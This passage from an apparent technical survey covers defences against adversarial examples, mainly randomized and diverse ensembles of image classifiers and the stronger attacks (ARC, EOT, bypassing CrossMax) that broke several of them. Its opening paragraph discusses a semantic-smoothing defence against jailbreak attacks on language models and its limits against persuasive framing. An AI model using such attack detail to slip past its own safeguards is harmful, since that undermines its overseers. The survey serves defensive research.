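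*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the character changes with rewrites that preserve the meaning, and adds a trained component called a policy network. Across three language models and three attacks, it reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than earlier defences. Rewriting suits the problem better than changing characters, because a model should give the same answer to two wordings of the same honest request, and a meaningless suffix is unlikely to survive rewording. It may not stop an attack in ordinary language, because a faithful rewrite will keep any persuasive framing that is part of the meaning.

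## Picking one of several models at random

Randomized smoothing sends every noisy copy of the input through the same model. A defender can instead leave the input unchanged and pick one of several models at random to classify it.

Suppose a defender has three models that all label a photograph correctly, and uses each with probability 1/3. The attacker knows the models and the probabilities but not which one will be used, and must choose a single change to the image. The outcome depends on k, the largest number of models that one change within the budget can fool. The table gives the chance of a correct answer under the best attack, assuming that the attacker can fool any one model alone and can push several models to the same wrong label.

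| k | Always the same model | Random pick | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The answer on the clean image never varies, so this is a pure case of decoupling. As with the three draws in the earlier penguin table, picking a model at random beats the vote only when k = 2.

A real set of images has a mixture of values of k. If k = 1 for a share a of the images and k = 2 for a share b, the random pick gets 2a/3 + b/3 of them right and the vote gets a, so the random pick does better only if b is larger than a. The random pick also runs one model instead of three. But an attacker who can submit the same image again may get a model that the image fools, while the vote gives the same answer every time.

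### Why mixing can beat a single classifier

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, where one side gains what the other loses. The defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to move each input. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices that neither side wants to change.

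They assume two labels, either of which can occur at any input, and an attacker who doesn't randomise. They also penalise the attacker, with weight λ, either for each input moved or for the distance it is moved. Under these assumptions, they prove that no pure equilibrium exists. They also prove that for any classifier h₁, the defender can find a second classifier h₂ such that a random mix of the two does better than h₁ alone, once the penalty is counted.

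For example, if h₁ separates the labels with a flat boundary, an attacker who is penalised for every move will move only the inputs that can cross it, which lie in a strip on either side. After the attack, the strip on the positive side holds only negative inputs, and the reverse is true on the other side. The defender's best reply, h₂, therefore swaps the labels in the two strips. An attack that carries an input just across the boundary fools h₁ but not h₂.

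Suppose the attacker scores 1 for each error, minus 0.3 for moving the input, and the defender uses h₁ 80% of the time. Against h₁ alone, the attacker scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for each correctly labelled input in the strips. Against the mix, the same move scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average. The mix also lets the attacker fool h₂ by moving an input from outside into a strip, but this works only 20% of the time, so it scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average and isn't worth doing.

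The theorem depends on the penalty. It requires the defender to use h₁ with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ. As λ shrinks towards zero, that lower limit rises towards 1, and at zero no mix qualifies. Standard evaluations don't penalise the attacker for moving an image within the budget, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Without the penalty, Pinot and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the best threshold stays in the middle. Their example uses two normal distributions on a line, much like Gao and colleagues' toy task.

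A mix can still help against an attacker who faces no penalty, if it protects more inputs than it exposes. In a small drawn example from the same paper, the attacker can fool the ordinary classifier on 8 points and an adversarially trained one on 7. Against an even mix of the ordinary classifier and h₂, two of the original 8 attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time, so the attacker fools the mix on 6.5 points on average. But the mix isn't decoupled, because h₂ mislabels clean inputs in the strips.

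### Letting both sides randomise

In a mixed equilibrium, each side chooses probabilities instead of a fixed move, and neither can gain by changing only its own. When k = 1 in the three-model example, the defender and the attacker each pick a model uniformly at random, so the attack works a third of the time. If the defender favoured one model, the attacker would target it.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier and colleagues, 2021) follows up on Pinot and colleagues' work. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022), this follow-up removes the assumptions about the attacker's strategy and strengthens the case for randomization.

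*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts the game to a finite list of known attacks and defences, so that linear programming can solve it from a table of results. The solution protects only against the attacks on the list. Adding a stronger attack can worsen the defender's best achievable result but never improve it.

### Replacing the random pick with a fixed rule

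With two labels, Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues' result means that there is always a fixed rule that does at least as well as picking a model at random. The three-model example shows one way to find such a rule.

Suppose the labels are "penguin" and "seal", both equally common, and k = 2. A majority vote gets nothing right under attack. But a defender could answer "penguin" whenever at least one model does. The attacker can't fool all three models, so this rule gets every penguin right and every seal wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, compared with 33% for picking a model at random.

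| Answer "penguin" if | Accuracy when k = 1 | Accuracy when k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at least one model does | 50% | 50% |
| at least two models do | 100% | 0% |
| all three models do | 50% | 50% |
| Average of the three rules | 67% | 33% |

The last row matches the random pick exactly, so the best fixed rule does at least as well, just as it did with the random thresholds in the toy model. The same averaging works for any number of models.

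With ten equally common labels, giving priority to "penguin" would save only one image in ten when k = 2, while the random pick would still save one in three. Other fixed rules might do better, but none matches the best random choice in the multiclass examples from Heredia, Sammut and colleagues. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a general method can remove the randomness from defences that add random noise to the input, while retaining the classifier's performance.

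### When a random pair beats both its members

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows exactly when picking between two models at random helps. The result holds for any two models, any number of labels and essentially any limit on the attacker.

Let η₁ and η₂ be the two models' error rates under attack. Let p be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change. A random pick beats both models if and only if

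$$p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

In that case the best choice is to use each model half the time, which gives an error rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p)$$

The term p appears because an attack on those images can succeed only half the time. If the condition fails, the defender should always use the more robust model. Uneven probabilities are never better than every other choice, so an ensemble is suspect if its designers found that 90% and 10% worked better than anything else.

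Picking one of M models at random can't bring the error under attack below the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the kth-lowest error rate among the models, whatever probabilities are used. Five models that each have 58% error under attack could in principle reach 11.6%, if the attacker could never fool more than one at a time. A random pick is also never less robust than the weakest model. Ensembles that average the models' scores don't have this guarantee, although that doesn't make them weaker in practice.

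### The ensemble that averaged gradients misjudged

Pinot and colleagues used their theory to build a defence called boosted adversarial training (BAT). They trained one model adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made for the first. They reported that picking the first model 80% of the time and the second 20% gave 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 42% for the first model alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

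They attacked the pair with PGD on the average loss of the two models. With only two models, they could compute this average exactly, so the attack wasn't weakened by too few random draws.

The reported 55% was probably too high. Ordinary training gives the second model no protection against attacks aimed at it, and in Dbouk and Shanbhag's copies of the defence it scored 0% at 8/255. Suppose the attacker fools the first model wherever possible and the second model everywhere else. The pair is then right at most 20% of the time on the 58% of images where the first model can be fooled, and 80% of the time on the other 42%. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most about 45%, ten points lower than reported.

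The averaged attack does badly because it favours a change that works somewhat on both models, when fooling one of them completely would do more damage. Suppose moving an image 1 unit right fools model A, moving it 1 unit up fools model B, and the budget is 1.2 units in any direction. Moving straight right or straight up fools one model. If both models have equal weight, the average gradient points along the diagonal, and moving 1.2 units that way shifts the image only 0.85 right and 0.85 up, which fools neither model.

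Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear models, the averaged attack is equivalent to attacking an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble. They also construct two linear models whose gradients cancel exactly, so the attack stays where it started even though a change well within the budget would fool one of the models.

More computation doesn't solve this problem. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the averaged attack ten random restarts, measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%. The restarts find changes with a higher average loss, but a change can raise the loss without making either model misclassify the input. This failure differs from those in BaRT and DiffPure, where attackers had poor gradients or too few steps.

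Their alternative, ARC, considers the models individually:

1. It goes through the models in order, starting with the one that the defender uses most.
2. For each model, it estimates the nearest decision boundary by treating the model as linear around the current image.
3. It adds enough of the direction towards that boundary to the existing change, then rescales the result to the permitted size.
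4. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's chance of a right answer doesn't increase.

ARC repeats this for a set number of steps. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the models are linear, there are only two labels, and every model is right on the clean image, ARC will find a change that fools at least one model whenever such a change exists. They don't prove that it finds the change that fools the most models.

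They retrained BAT pairs with a weight of about 0.9 on the first model, chosen to maximise accuracy under the averaged attack. The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | First model, PGD | First model, ARC | Pair, averaged PGD | Pair, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
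| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The apparent advantage of 10 to 15 points disappears under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the pair is less robust than the first model alone, by about five points on CIFAR-10. However, that figure comes from attacking the pair with ARC but the single model with PGD. With ARC on both, the gap is under two points.

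On SVHN, ARC measured 52.0% accuracy for the pair, three points higher than for the first model alone, but this gain can't be real. The attacker can always fool the second model and can fool the first on 51% of images, so Dbouk and Shanbhag's later bound limits any random mix of the two to 50% accuracy. ARC must therefore have missed some successful attacks. Its results are better estimates than the averaged attack's, but they are still upper limits on the true accuracy.

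ARC also worked against an ensemble of three models that the DVERGE method had trained not to share weaknesses. Each model kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the others, which suggests that k is usually 1. When each model was equally likely to be used, the ensemble scored 43.4% under the averaged attack but 14.9% under ARC, which means that an average of 2.6 of the three models were wrong on each attacked image. The transfer test did not show this because it used changes made for one model, while ARC searches for a change that works on several.

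### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag then used their theory to design a better ensemble. Their method, BARRE, starts with one adversarially trained model. It starts the next model from a copy of those weights and trains it on adversarial examples made for the whole random ensemble, including the new model. This keeps every member reasonably robust, which BAT had failed to do. During training, BARRE also recalculates the probability of picking each model.

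They compared BARRE with a simpler ensemble whose models had the same adversarial training but different random starting weights. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ARC as the attack in every row.

| Network | Method | Number of models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 1 | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-20 | Independent models | 5 | 73.9% | 45.8% |
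| ResNet-20 | BARRE | 5 | 76.3% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 1 | 81.0% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Independent models | 4 | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-18 | BARRE | 4 | 83.5% | 52.1% |

BARRE improves accuracy under attack by 3 to 5 points without losing any clean accuracy, so the gain doesn't come from added errors. This is modest evidence that randomness can do what Gao and colleagues asked for. The independent models show the effect of the random pick most clearly, because their clean accuracy hardly changes, and they account for most of BARRE's improvement.

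The gain is small because the models still share most of their weaknesses. A BARRE pair of ResNet-20 networks scored 44.4% under attack. If the second model is about as robust as the first and the defender uses each half the time, Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula gives a p of about 5%. The attacker can fool each model on 58% of images, and can fool both with the same change on nearly all of those.

A deterministic ensemble does equally well under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with MRBoost, which averages the scores of all its models. With four ResNet-18 networks, accuracy under attack was 52.2% for MRBoost and 52.1% for BARRE, and clean accuracy was 85.1% for MRBoost and 83.5% for BARRE. But MRBoost runs all four networks for every image, while BARRE runs only one.

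Picking a model at random therefore mainly saves computation. BARRE, which picks from five ResNet-20 networks, uses 81 million operations per image and reaches 47.4% accuracy under attack. A single adversarially trained MobileNetV1 uses 312 million for 46.2%, and a single ResNet-18 uses 1.1 billion for 48.7%. The defender still has to train and store five models, and a stronger attack than ARC could shrink BARRE's advantage.

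### What remains when the attacker knows the pick

If the attacker knows which model will answer, the ensemble is only as robust as that model. The difference between this accuracy and the accuracy with a hidden pick shows how much the secrecy contributes. For the ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10, the approximate figures are:

| Ensemble | Pick known | Pick hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAT pair | 38% | 40.7% |
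| Three DVERGE models | 0% | 14.9% |
| Five independent adversarially trained models | 42% | 45.8% |

The 38% holds if the defender uses the first BAT model 90% of the time, and the 42% holds if all five independent models are as robust as the single one in the previous table. The independent models keep more than nine-tenths of their accuracy under attack when the attacker knows which one was picked. They depend much less on secrecy than DiffPure did in Liu and colleagues' test, because adversarial training has made each of them robust.

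### Random parts inside one network

Storing several networks takes a lot of memory, so a defender may prefer to make part of one network random. *Faults That Fortify* lists several ways to do this, including adding noise to the intermediate layers, which makes the network an implicit ensemble, and randomly changing the weights or their numerical precision. A defender could also switch at random between normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, or replace some learned filters with random projections.

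Each setting of the random part acts as a separate model, so the results for ensembles apply here too. The settings share most of their weights, so one change to an input will probably fool many of them. Gao and colleagues broke random activation pruning with plain PGD, which is consistent with this.

Adversarial training can make such a network robust at every setting. By Dbouk and Shanbhag's upper bound, choosing a setting at random then leaves the network at least as robust as its weakest setting. That alone doesn't justify the randomness, because a defender could always use the most robust setting instead. To justify it, an evaluation has to compare the whole defence with that best fixed setting, using equally strong attacks on both.

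The choice of attack matters as much as it did for BAT. If the network switches between a few levels of precision, an evaluator can attack them one after another, as ARC does, instead of relying on their average gradient. Random projections or continuous noise have too many possible settings for this, so the evaluator would have to use a sample of them and check the resulting attack on fresh draws.

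The undervolting method in *Faults That Fortify* avoids this difficulty because it is random only during training. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues used the lowest voltage at which training still finished reliably. They measured the resulting errors by multiplying the same numbers a billion times, and found that nearly all the errors were in the least significant digits. Running an already trained model at the lower voltage left its clean accuracy almost unchanged.

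Researchers trained three small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, at normal and reduced voltage, then attacked all of them at normal voltage using 100 steps of PGD. The networks trained at reduced voltage were more accurate under attack, whether the training was ordinary or adversarial, and took 34–39% less power to train.

The result needs testing on larger networks and with stronger attacks. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three, and Omidi and colleagues suggest that its extra layers absorb the small errors before they reach the output. They expect networks with more linear layers to absorb less, but have not yet tested this.

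## Training models that do not share weaknesses

Picking a model at random gained the BARRE ensembles only a few points because one change to an image usually fooled several of their models. Some training methods try to reduce this overlap directly by making the models in an ensemble fail on different changes.

### Defining transferability

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, define transferability one image at a time. Suppose an attack on model F turns an image x, with correct label y, into A(x). The attack transfers to model G if both models get the original right and the attacked version wrong:

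$$T(F,G,x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad F(x)=G(x)=y,\;\; F(A(x))\neq y \;\text{ and }\; G(A(x))\neq y$$

If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, both models must give that label. The transfer rate is the share of all images for which T = 1. It therefore falls when the models' weaknesses differ more, but also when F becomes harder to fool or either model makes more errors on clean images.

### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

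Training two models to have orthogonal gradients does not guarantee that adversarial examples will fail to transfer between them. If the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), a tiny step along one model's gradient has no effect on the other model's output. But Yang and colleagues point out that two models' decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together even when their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere.

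Two models, F and G, can have gradients at right angles and still be fooled by the same change. Suppose F's boundary is a zigzag of 45-degree slopes and G's is its mirror image, falling wherever F's rises. The gradients are at right angles everywhere except at the corners. But if the zigzags are only 0.01 high, both boundaries lie within 0.01 of the same straight line, so a change that carries an image just over 0.01 past that line fools both models.

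Smoothness rules out such zigzags. A model is β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β per unit of distance. A linear loss has β = 0, and a loss with a sharp zigzag has no finite β.

The paper's lower bound on the rate of targeted transfer has the form

$$\Pr(T=1)\;\ge\; C - k\sqrt{1-S_{\min}}$$

where S_min is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input. The bound rises as the gradients become more alike. C falls and k rises as the models become less smooth, so gradient similarity then reveals less about transfer. For an attack that always fools F, the full expression is

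$$1-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\epsilon+c_F}{\epsilon+c_G}-\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+c_G}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$$

Here η_F and η_G are the error rates of F and G on clean images. The term c_F is the largest value, over all inputs, of the loss change the attack needs divided by the gradient's length. The term c_G is the smallest such value for G. Both include an allowance for β. If F and G are the same model, every successful attack on F also fools G, but c_F is at least as large as c_G, so the fraction containing both is at least 1 and the bound is zero or less. The formula shows the direction of the effect, but the bound can be far too weak to predict a transfer rate.

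The upper bound is more useful for a defender:

$$\Pr(T=1)\;\le\;\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two models' average losses on clean images. In the denominator, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on any clean image, B is the greatest gradient length, and S_max is the highest cosine similarity between the gradients. The bound holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive.

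The factor multiplying εB is 2 when the gradients are identical and 1.71 when they are orthogonal. Making the gradients orthogonal therefore shrinks that term by less than 15%, while halving their length halves it. An attacker can move diagonally between two orthogonal gradients and still make 71% as much progress against each model as a direct attack on that model would.

The proof of the upper bound does not rely on the attack targeting F, so the bound covers any change within the budget, including one designed to fool both models. Picking a model at random does not protect against that kind of change. However, S_max is the highest similarity over all possible inputs, and training can only control the gradients near the training images.

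### The TRS training loss

Yang and colleagues turn the theory into a training method, also called TRS, for an ensemble of N models. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(F_i(x),y)+\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big[\lambda_a\big|\cos(\nabla\ell_i,\nabla\ell_j)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_i\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_j\|_2\big)\Big]$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over the models. The rest applies to every pair of models, and λ_a and λ_b set how much each part counts.

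The cosine term pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. Without the absolute value, training would make them point in opposite directions, and the models' predictions would conflict.

The last term penalises long gradients at the training image and at the worst point within a distance δ of it, found with six steps of PGD. Yang and colleagues use gradient length because β is hard to control directly. This term would also protect a single model, because a small change to the image cannot raise the loss much if the gradient is short throughout the neighbourhood. A TRS ensemble could therefore become more robust without its models becoming more different from each other.

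The search makes training slow. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds on a single graphics card, while the next slowest method tested took 350.

### ADP, GAL and DVERGE

Yang and colleagues compare TRS with three other methods that aim for diversity:

- ADP, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, spreads out the scores that the models give to wrong labels, so that they disagree about which wrong answer is most likely.
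- GAL, by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), reduces the cosine similarity between the models' gradients but does nothing about smoothness.
- *DVERGE* (2020) targets non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that an attacker can fake with a small change. It alters an image so that one model detects the features of a different image, then trains the other models to keep the original label.

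The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under white-box PGD for ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks. The attack used 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 50 steps on CIFAR-100. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would be 0.031.

| Dataset and budget | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, clean | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
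| MNIST, 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 66.3% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, 0.15 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 24.8% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.6% | 88.3% | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 2.9% | 7.8% | 35.7% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.01 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.02 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

TRS is the most robust of the four throughout, but on photographs it fails at budgets well below the usual one. ADP and GAL offer almost no protection. Yang and colleagues attribute the better results in the original ADP and GAL papers to attacks with too few steps. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, increasing the attack from 50 steps to 1,000 cut ADP's accuracy from 9.0% to 2.9%. *DVERGE* also reports a sign of gradient masking in an ADP ensemble of eight models. The ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy against a white-box attacker but only 0.4% against examples made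 for other models, even though the white-box attacker knows more.

DVERGE ensembles are more robust when they contain more models. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, accuracy was 2.2% with three models, 5.2% with five and 10.7% with eight. Even with eight, accuracy is far below that of a single adversarially trained network, which keeps more than 40% at about the same budget.

### How much comes from diversity

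Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles with only one of the two extra terms. These figures are for 50 steps of PGD.

| Extra terms in the loss | MNIST, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient similarity only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothness only | 80.7% | 13.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.1% |

Reducing gradient similarity alone does not improve robustness, as the theory predicts. When combined with smoothness, it adds 4.4 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Most of TRS's robustness therefore comes from the smoothness term, which would also protect a single model.

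Diversity adds little to adversarial training either. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, three adversarially trained models had a conditional robust accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 76.6% when Yang and colleagues added the TRS terms. A few extra errors on clean images could produce this difference. The clearest gain was on MNIST with a budget of 0.40, where conditional robust accuracy against examples made for other models rose from 8.1% to 98.5%.

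Smoothness may even make models more alike. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2024) found in *LOTOS* that lowering it made each model in an ensemble more robust but increased the transfer of adversarial examples between them.

The two findings can both be true if they count transfer differently. Suppose an attack on F succeeds on 80 of 100 images and also fools G on 40 of those 80. After smoothing, it succeeds on 40 images and also fools G on 28 of those 40. Yang and colleagues' transfer rate, measured over all 100 images, falls from 40% to 28%, while the share of successful attacks that transfer rises from 50% to 70%.

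LOTOS counteracts the effect by making corresponding layers of the models respond to different directions in their input. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 points against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the same result and adds that most earlier methods for diverse ensembles either need a lot of computation or considerably reduce accuracy.

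### Attacking every model at once

Yang and colleagues measured transfer inside an ensemble by attacking one model at a time with 50 steps of PGD and testing the resulting adversarial examples on the others. Each model was easy to fool alone. Only the DVERGE and TRS ensembles had low transfer rates between their models.

TRS also resists examples made for models outside the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 0.02, it kept 76.1% accuracy against 18 such examples per image, compared with 14.5% against the white-box attack. Low transfer mainly hinders attackers who don't have access to the models.

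The paper doesn't specify how TRS combines its models' outputs into a prediction, and Yang and colleagues did not test random routing. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested it when they extended their ARC test of DVERGE to three-network ensembles trained with ADP and TRS. The results were similar to those for DVERGE. Most examples made for one network failed on the others, but ARC reduced accuracy more than AutoPGD did, by a large margin for TRS.

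Ordinary ensembles can be even easier to attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that standard PGD without EOT produced examples that fooled every model in a randomized ensemble whose models had the same architecture and were trained only on clean images.

Research from 2025 and 2026 still mostly measures transfer one model at a time. *CEAR* (2026), which trains varied networks and adds certificates, attacks each network in turn and counts how often the attack succeeds across the ensemble. *Learning from Peers* (2025) uses a similar test but criticises DVERGE and related methods for training each model against its own weaknesses and neglecting those of the whole ensemble. It argues that this leaves the ensemble weaker when an attacker targets the models together.

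*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) adds indirect evidence. It reviews attacks that use several known models to fool one that the attacker can't see. These attacks consistently did best against convolutional networks, the type in most of these ensembles, though results varied more against transformers. A change that fools several models at once therefore tends to exploit a weakness that other models share.

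*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests systems that detect network intrusions. Under transferred attacks, its ordinary ensembles had an average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.87, which was lower than that of some individual models. If ensembles can fail even against transferred attacks, low transfer between models is unlikely to protect an ensemble against an attack designed for all its models. Neither paper tests this on models trained with TRS.

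### The multi-resolution ensemble

A defender can also look for different weaknesses inside one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combine random changes to the input with votes from the network's inner layers. Their defence has three parts:

1. It copies a CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then enlarges every copy to the same size. Each copy receives random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The network sees all four copies at once.
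2. A simple linear classifier reads each of several inner layers and scores every label.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate the result through extreme confidence. For each label, it then subtracts the highest score that any layer gives it. Finally, it takes the third-highest remaining score for each label, or the median when it combines separate models.

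Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three models, and their scores for "penguin" and "seal" on an image are (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 20). Averaging gives 3 for "penguin" and 7.7 for "seal", so "seal" wins. The first step of CrossMax turns the scores into (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and the second step doesn't change them. The medians are 0 for "penguin" and −2 for "seal", so "penguin" wins.

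To justify using inner layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested whether attacks transfer between them. They attacked one layer's classifier at a time and found that early, middle and late layers formed roughly separate groups. An attack on one group mostly left the other groups' predictions unchanged.

Without adversarial training, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 71.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. They used three networks, each with its own layer votes, and tested them with the randomized version of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41.4%, and adding layer votes raised this to 53.1%. The best published models at the time had 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Attacks on the defence also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of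 real robustness.

### What a stronger attack found

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and found severe gradient masking. The loss around a test image had many sharp spikes where an attack could get stuck. Fixing the random draw made the loss much smoother, and averaging over draws made it somewhat smoother.

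They also replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed an adversarial example near every input, then ran the original evaluation's attack. It found one only 60% of the time.

In their own attack, they targeted a copy of the defence that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. Each row below adds to the attack in the row above, starting from PGD. The tests used 100 images and a budget of 8/255.

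| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Target the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Retune the steps, draws and loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combine with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Bypassing CrossMax, a deterministic rule, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, and adding EOT lowered it by another 5. The sizes of these drops depend on the order of the steps, and the later retuning also used more draws. Even so, much of the apparent protection came from CrossMax hiding useful gradients.

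In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's test, the groups of layers failed separately, but they did not protect the network when the attacker targeted their average. The network's accuracy under that attack was 11%, far below the 48.7% for a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the BARRE comparison.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack the networks behind the 71.9% claim, because those networks aren't public. Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of their report allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. The figures above come from the corrected version, for which they saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program.

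### Why models trained on the same data fail together

Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the labels, and models trained on the same images learn many of the same patterns. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that almost no successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 model, with perturbations of up to 8/255, were specific to one set of weights.

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this in their appendix. Take a task with two labels and two models that each misclassify at most a share r of clean inputs. If an attack fails on the first model with probability α, it fails on the second with probability at most

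$$\alpha+2r+\rho$$

where ρ limits how far the distribution of attacked inputs may differ from that of clean ones. The idea is that two accurate models must agree almost everywhere that clean inputs are common.

This doesn't explain transfer between accurate image classifiers. Suppose a model gets 95% of clean images right and 95% of attacked images wrong, and the attack never changes an image's true label. The images it misclassifies make up at most 5% of the clean distribution but 95% of the attacked one, so ρ must be at least 90%. The formula then allows a failure rate of 105%, so it sets no limit. Shared patterns in the training data are a better explanation, one that doesn't require attacked images to be statistically similar to clean ones.

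Preventing a model from using a pattern that another model relies on can also make it less accurate. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble, 91.9% for DVERGE and 86.7% for TRS, although some of TRS's loss may come from its smoothness term. A defender could avoid this trade-off by giving the models different information, for instance from separate sensors.

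## Separate sensors and frequency bands

A camera and a laser scanner measure the same car in different ways, so a change that fools a model using one may not fool a model using the other. For this route to decoupling, Gao and colleagues cite *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022). (Its first author, Karren Yang, is not the Yang of TRS.)

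### One attacked input out of three

Each kind of input is a modality, and a fusion model combines several of them into one answer. Yang and colleagues let the attacker change one modality within a budget while the others stay clean:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\; x_{-i}),\, y\big)$$

Here x_i is the attacked input and x_{-i} stands for all the others. They argue that sensors with no physical link rarely fail together. They tested three tasks, each with three inputs:

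| Dataset | Task | Inputs | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Name the action in a kitchen video | Video frames, motion, audio | 8/256 for frames and motion, 0.8 for audio |
| KITTI | Find cars, pedestrians and cyclists | Colour image, depth from lidar, depth from stereo cameras | 16/256 for each |
| CMU-MOSI | Judge a film reviewer's opinion | Video, audio, text | 8/256 for video, 0.8 for audio, one replaced word per sentence |

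Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The attack was PGD with 10 steps, except on text.

Changing one input was enough to make an ordinary fusion model fail, even when its other two inputs were clean. On EPIC-Kitchens, its accuracy at naming actions fell from 30.2% to 0.0% whichever input the attacker changed. On CMU-MOSI, replacing one word per sentence cut accuracy from 79.8% to 39.5%, which is worse than guessing between the two labels.

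Averaging the scores of three single-input models failed in the same way. The attacker can push one model's score for a wrong label so high that it outweighs the other two models' scores. CrossMax is meant to solve the same problem for the layers of a network.

### Finding the odd one out

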